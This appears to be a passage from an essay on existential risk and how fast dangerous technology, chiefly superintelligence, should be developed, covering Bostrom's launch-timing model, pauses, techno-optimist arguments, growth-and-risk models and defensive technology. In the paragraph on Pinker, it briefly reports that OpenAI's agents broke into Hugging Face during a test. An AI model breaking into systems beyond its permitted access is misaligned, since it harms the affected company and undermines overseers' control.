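In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive today will otherwise die fairly soon. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them 1,400 by keeping their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, so if the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy whenever the risk of killing everyone is below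 about 97%. If the technology extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would take a 97% risk of dying for a small chance of a very long life, and Bostrom also models people who value extra years less once they have many. More importantly, developers can usually wait and make the system safer. In his basic timing model, the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls steadily at a rate *r*, while people die at a rate *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one. The best time to launch is

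*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or immediately, if this is negative. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year, the formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 5 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
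| 50% | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

When safety work is slow, waiting may achieve too little to be worthwhile, and when it is very fast, the work is soon finished. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, so 2.5% of people die in the first year, but the actual rate is 0.76% (62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people). With the actual rate, the best delay for a 10% risk that falls by 20% a year rises from five weeks to more than five years. The correction matters less for long delays, because today's population would grow older and die at a higher rate.

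Bostrom tries many variations. Caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, while a large improvement in the quality of life after the launch favours hurrying. He also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system they can study directly, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. That favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before its full release, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

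His position differs from his 2003 one mainly because he counts different people, and the 2003 paper had already said that someone who cares only about existing people must balance speed against safety. In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he left out the analysis from the standpoint of existential risk, which is needed to decide which timing is best overall. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

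Selfish decision-makers make the problem worse. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. An elderly executive might therefore launch a system that his grandchildren would want him to delay.

### Starting a pause and ending it

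A pause that sounds good in theory may go badly in practice. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another when it would help. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computers and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent if people keep putting off its end.

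The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company uses its lead for safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. The company needs no new power over anyone, but it may gain only a few months, and the companies' own pauses in 2026 were short. A government can hold back every company in its territory for longer, though it may exempt its own military. A worldwide ban with strict inspections could last as long as safety required, but it could also last much longer, because nobody could show that the danger had passed by continuing development elsewhere.

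A treaty could limit this danger by naming the tests that would end the pause and by expiring after two years unless its members renewed it. Members would then have to explain what the pause had achieved before extending it. But every government would also know from the expiry date when to be ready to race.

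## Whether new technology solves the problem instead

Londoners stopped dying of cholera in the late nineteenth century because engineers built sewers and waterworks, and nobody had to make Londoners wiser first. Techno-optimists think new technology can remove most dangers in the same way, including those that technology itself creates. They can accept that power has grown faster than wisdom, but they deny that more wisdom is the cure (step 4), and they think slowing down (step 5) delays the technology that would solve the problem.

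### The optimists' case

The physicist David Deutsch defends the most general form of this reply in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem the laws of physics don't make insoluble. In *The Principle of Optimism*, an online extract from the book's chapter on optimism, he writes that when people fail, it is always because "we did not know enough, in time". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a commentary on his ideas, stresses that he claims only that people could solve these problems, not that they will. It also raises the awkward case of a terrorist group that learns to build nuclear weapons, where the trouble seems to be too much knowledge. Deutsch thinks open societies correct their mistakes faster than their enemies do, so they can stay ahead if they keep making progress.

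On this view, slowing down protects people only from dangers they have already thought of. The French researchers who found HIV in 1983, for example, detected it by testing for an enzyme that Howard Temin and David Baltimore had discovered in 1970 while studying tumour viruses in animals. If biologists had stopped such work in the 1960s because it looked dangerous, doctors would have faced the AIDS epidemic without the means to identify its cause.

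Deutsch also argues that caution favours continued innovation, contrary to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid innovations nobody has shown to be safe. More knowledge and wealth would have helped the civilisations that collapsed in the past, and we can't rule out fatal gaps in our own knowledge. The weakness of this argument is that none of those civilisations could have invented something that killed everyone. A short delay also carries very little natural risk. On Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance of a natural existential catastrophe during a ten-year pause would be about 1 in 100,000. Deutsch's argument is much stronger against a permanent halt than against a short pause.

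The psychologist Steven Pinker worries more about the effects of talking about doom. In a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018) on existential threats, he argues that a long list of imagined catastrophes distracts people from the serious threats of nuclear war and climate change and tempts them to give up. He thinks stories of AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and that engineers test a system before they trust it with anything important. The attack on Hugging Face weakens his point about testing, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. For nuclear weapons, Pinker recommends smaller arsenals and a promise not to strike first, which are forms of restraint.

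In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) believes that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". His examples include the Green Revolution for starvation, vaccines for pandemics, and air conditioning for heat. According to VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes techno optimist manifesto, names enemies*, he counts "trust and safety" among the enemies of progress.

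Andreessen's vaccine example leaves out the public health work needed after a vaccine is invented. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, yet smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. It disappeared only after the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign in 1967 to find cases and vaccinate the people around them. Andreessen also notes that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. But there are about three times as many Americans now, and the climate responds to total emissions.

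Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, offers a version of this argument that is easier to defend. In *Towards a Philosophy of Safety* (2022), he treats safety as one of the things progress achieves, alongside speed and comfort, but says people have to work for it. Road travel is a good example. In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, and today the figure is a little over one. Engineers contributed better brakes, seat belts and airbags, and governments contributed driving tests and drink-driving laws. Crawford would like people to look for dangers before anyone is harmed, which societies have rarely done.

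### Taking the lead out of petrol

In 1923 American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run more smoothly. Lead damages the brain, especially in children. Some doctors warned against the additive within two years, but the companies kept selling it for half a century.

The technical solution came indirectly, through the catalytic converter, which turns most of the carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in a car's exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the catalyst, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol, and refiners found other ways to make fuel that didn't damage engines. James Pirkle and his colleagues reported in 1994 that the lead used in American petrol fell by 99.8% between 1976 and 1990. Over roughly the same period, Americans drove more than ever, but the average lead level in their blood fell by 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre.

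Catalytic converters were a technological success that made a strict law affordable, but manufacturers fitted them because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required two kinds of exhaust pollution to be cut by about 90% within five years. Manufacturers didn't yet know how to do this, and the government later gave them more time. The government also made larger petrol stations sell unleaded fuel from 1974, and in 1985 it ordered refiners to remove about 90% of the lead from the leaded petrol they still sold. Drivers would not have bought many converters voluntarily, because each would have paid the full price and received almost none of the benefit of cleaner air.

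Even so, the phase-out of leaded petrol came late. Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

### Aschenbrenner's formula

Economists have a mathematical version of the hope that richer societies will make themselves safer. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divides the economy into a part that makes ordinary consumption goods and a part that makes safety goods, such as pollution controls, secure laboratories and arms treaties. The hazard rate is then

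risk = constant × *C*<sup>*ε*</sup> × *H*<sup>−*β*</sup>

where *C* is total consumption output and *H* is total safety output. The exponent *ε* says how strongly consumption raises the risk, and *β* how strongly safety lowers it.

Suppose *ε* is 1 and *β* is 0.5. Doubling consumption then doubles the risk, and safety output has to quadruple to cancel the increase, because the square root of four is two:

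| Consumption | Safety output | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Stays the same | × 2 |
| Doubles | Doubles | × 1.41 |
| Doubles | Quadruples | Unchanged |
| Doubles | × 8 | × 0.71 |

The second row describes a society that always spends the same share of its income on safety. After its economy doubles ten times, the risk would be 32 times as high. Aschenbrenner thinks the real world probably has an *ε* larger than *β*, because the danger has grown over the past century even though people seem to spend a larger share of their output on safety. He admits he couldn't find good data on that spending.

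Growing wealth could still save this society, because as people get richer, another meal or coat matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy a comfortable life matters more. Economists use *γ* to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption makes the next dollar worth only about 35% as much to them. When *γ* is above 1, as most studies suggest, people in Aschenbrenner's model eventually move workers and scientists into safety work fast enough to bring the risk down.

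The risk therefore rises while people are fairly poor, then falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar one for inequality. The curve would explain the time of perils without people becoming more virtuous, since the people in the model remain selfish and impatient.

But if *ε* is too much larger than *β*, a catastrophe is certain in the model even when nearly everyone works on safety. Survival requires (*ε* − *β*)/*β* to be smaller than a number that measures how productive research is, which economists put between 0.5 and 2. In the worked example, (1 − 0.5)/0.5 is 1, so that society can survive if the number is at the high end of the range but not if it is at the low end. Aschenbrenner suspects that the low end is more realistic.

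### Whether faster is safer

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that consumption isn't the main cause of the largest risks. Burning more fuel warms the climate, but the danger from an engineered virus or a rogue AI depends on what people know how to make, and people could buy fewer goods without reducing either danger. He adds that technology helps to produce both consumption and safety in the model, so a result proved for consumption may not hold for technology.

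The revised model answers most of this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the risk depend directly on technology:

risk = constant × *A*<sup>*α*</sup> × *x*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like disease monitoring or by banning profitable but dangerous techniques. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption where it was, *x* falls by half, and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it also falls by half. As long as *β* is larger than *α*, people can use progress to become safer without becoming poorer. If *γ* is above 1, they will eventually give up enough possible consumption for safety to have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

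In their illustrative simulation, the risk today is 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. But with their numbers, the formula implies that the risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it would take more than a thousand years to reach a hundredth of its peak.

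Their case for speed is that people who develop technology faster spend less time at each dangerous stage. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade in Aschenbrenner's earlier model as larger yearly risks over fewer years. Whether it is a good trade depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that, at today's pace, humanity needs 100 years to get through a stage with a risk of 0.1% a year:

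| What creates the danger | Chance of surviving at today's pace | At twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Having dangerous technology | 90% | 95% |
| Each new invention, at any speed | 90% | 90% |
| Inventing quickly (twice the pace brings four times the yearly risk) | 90% | 82% |

Nuclear arsenals belong in the first row, because a war could start in any year the weapons exist. A permanent halt would be the worst policy there, since the risk would never end. The first attempt to build an AI more capable than people belongs in the second or third row, where a permanent halt would be the safest policy. The case for speed is therefore weakest for AI, the technology that most worries Ord.

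Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this ambiguity, but think good policy makes it more likely that faster progress lowers the risk. In the abstract of a later version (2025), they write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", though this doesn't mean that faster growth is always safer.

Some techno-optimists have welcomed the research, including the newsletter that published *AI acceleration*, whose title describes acceleration as the solution to AI risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results don't support resisting heavy regulation of AI, as Andreessen does. In their model, wealth makes people safer largely because rich people accept strict rules sooner.

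### When money can't buy safety

Thorstad also doubts that a society can always become safer by putting more work into safety. No number of extra workers could stop a large asteroid today. People would first have to develop a way to deflect one, and anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord and other pessimists oppose research on deflection for this reason. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro gave the same warning in a 1994 article.

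A system for deflecting asteroids could add more risk than it removes. If asteroids carry a one-in-a-million risk of extinction per century, even a perfect system can remove only that risk. If it also created a 1 in 100,000 chance per century that someone would use it to cause an extinction, the total risk would be ten times as high as before. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, so the problem isn't entirely hypothetical, although that asteroid was far too small to threaten humanity.

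Trammell and Aschenbrenner could reply that their model counts a ban as a safety measure, so people could become safer by giving up deflection. That is true, but the added safety would come from restraint rather than a new invention.

A harder problem is that both models assume a planner who weighs the costs and benefits for everyone, which real governments don't do. When one country makes the whole world safer, its own citizens get only a small part of the benefit, so Thorstad expects each country to leave most of the work to others. Economists accept that the corresponding curve for pollution won't bend soon enough to prevent serious environmental damage, though it may bend soon enough to prevent the worst warming.

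Greater wealth may not reduce risk when countries or companies are rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, one commenter points out that a country may build dangerous weapons because it fears conquest, however rich it is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing AI companies, rather than a single planner, choosing between speed and safety. In this model, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much the companies already have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that society may lock in an AI system's values before noticing the danger, and then never spend on safety even though it had the means.

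Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing technology could lower the total risk if policy is bad enough for long enough. Much of their disagreement with people who see a wisdom gap is about whether policy is that bad.

### Defences that come too late

Trial and error works only if people survive their errors. After fifty years of leaded petrol, there were still doctors, engineers and legislators to put things right. A defence against an existential catastrophe is useless if it arrives afterwards, so techno-optimists have to show that defences will come in time, as well as that people can invent them. Deutsch himself writes "in time", which leaves open the possibility that they won't.

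In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap, simple method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is a recipe for ruin can depend on what people have already built. For example, long-range nuclear missiles would have been much less dangerous if an effective shield had come first. Nielsen also fears "dominant" recipes that no defence could stop. The only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

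An invented example shows how much the order matters. Suppose a weapon arrives in 10 years and a complete defence in 20, and that in each year between them there is a 2% chance of catastrophe:

| What people speed up | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 18% |
| Both, to twice the pace | Year 5 | Year 10 | 10% |
| Only the weapon | Year 5 | Year 20 | 26% |
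| Only the defence | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic argument for speed concerns the second row, in which everything moves faster together. They warn that the argument doesn't apply when some technologies move ahead of others. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology advances. Faster progress then reduces a fair chance of long-term survival to zero.

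A fast pandemic would leave very little time to develop new protections. If infections kept doubling every three days, 100 cases would become a billion in about 70 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, hopes to have vaccines ready 100 days after someone identifies a new threat. In practice, people would stay at home and slow the spread, as they did in 2020. But for a much deadlier virus, masks, clean air and early detection would have to be in place before the outbreak.

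It is also hard to know which defences to prepare. Nielsen observes that if people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take a superhuman intelligence. Any list of dangers that people draw up will therefore leave out the ones only such an intelligence could discover.

### Choosing which technologies come first

If the order in which technologies arrive matters, people could try to change it. In 2002, Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a strategy he called differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), which he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc".

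Buterin wants people to build technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as air filters, sewage tests for viruses, and software mathematically proven to be free of certain bugs. He prefers defences that don't put a government or company in charge of everyone, so his plan is almost the opposite of Bostrom's panopticon. It avoids most of the complaints about paternalism because measures like filtering the air in a school don't require forbidding anything.

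However, defensive technology is often hard to separate from offensive technology. A country with a missile shield could be more willing to strike first because it would no longer fear retaliation. Scientists who want to prepare a vaccine may need to study how a virus could become more dangerous. Nielsen gives the example of technologies that enhance the human brain, which might help people keep up with a rogue AI but would also create new opportunities for misuse.

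Defence may also fail to keep up. Even Buterin, a committed techno-optimist, suggested in January 2025 that governments prepare a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, to give people time to get ready. He would use it only if milder measures, such as making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, weren't enough.

Slowing the dangerous work may gain less time than one would expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a formula for the delay when developers devote a smaller share of their growing resources to research. In the formula's simplest form, if those resources grew by about 65% a year and developers were four years from a milestone, halving the research share would delay them by only about 15 months. The growing total would soon make up for the smaller share, so defenders would have to use the delay well.

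Nielsen proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up safety and capability together. He compares people who deny the danger to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and acts as if nothing were wrong. He thinks those who see no remedy except stopping have given up too early. He asks why a society produces too little safety and how to correct that. Companies will sell safety that protects the buyer, such as a car with good brakes. They have much less reason to supply safety that protects everyone, including people who don't pay for it, so governments or charities have to fund it.

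### Offence and defence in software

Computer security offers a measured case of attack and defence improving together. Anyone who wants to repair a flaw in a program first has to find it, and so does anyone who wants to exploit it. DARPA, the research agency of the American Defense Department, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that do both without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used software and counted how many the systems found and repaired:

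| | Flaws planted | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-final, August 2024 | 59 | 22 | 15 |
| Final, August 2025 | 63 | 54 | 43 |

The systems in the final also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152, far less than a team of human experts would charge.

In the final, the systems repaired about 80% of the flaws they found, up from 68% a year earlier, so by one measure defenders made progress. But the number they found and couldn't repair rose from 7 to 11, and an attacker may need only one. Attackers were improving too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work.

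A fix also protects only the people who install it. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, because their owners hadn't updated them.

Software is a fairly favourable case for optimists, because one company can send a fix to a billion machines overnight, and people can try again after most attacks. Defenders against a pathogen have to manufacture vaccines, ship them, and persuade people to take them. A good result in the DARPA contest is therefore only weak evidence that defenders would outpace someone designing pathogens.

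### How much wisdom this requires

Developing the defence first takes foresight to see a danger coming, patience to pay for protection before anything has gone wrong, and coordination to stop rivals from racing ahead. These are much the same qualities that Ord says humanity lacks. Nielsen quotes von Neumann's 1955 essay on surviving technology, where he declined to offer a complete solution and named only the human qualities needed: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Von Neumann didn't think human error had caused the crisis, but he still thought good judgement was the way through it.

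The techno-optimist approach therefore still requires wisdom, but less of it. The American senators who passed their version of the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0 had to set a demanding target and leave engineers to meet it. They didn't have to agree about the good life or become more compassionate. Similarly, a handful of officials can run a contest for software defences. Such steps are much easier to imagine than growth in humanity's virtues, a proposal Thorstad finds very short on detail.

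In 1970, though, voters could see and smell the smog, whereas nobody can see a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. The early evidence on how much people will pay to prevent such dangers is discouraging. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of its output. They think this greatly understates the real spending, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would be about 0.01% of world output.
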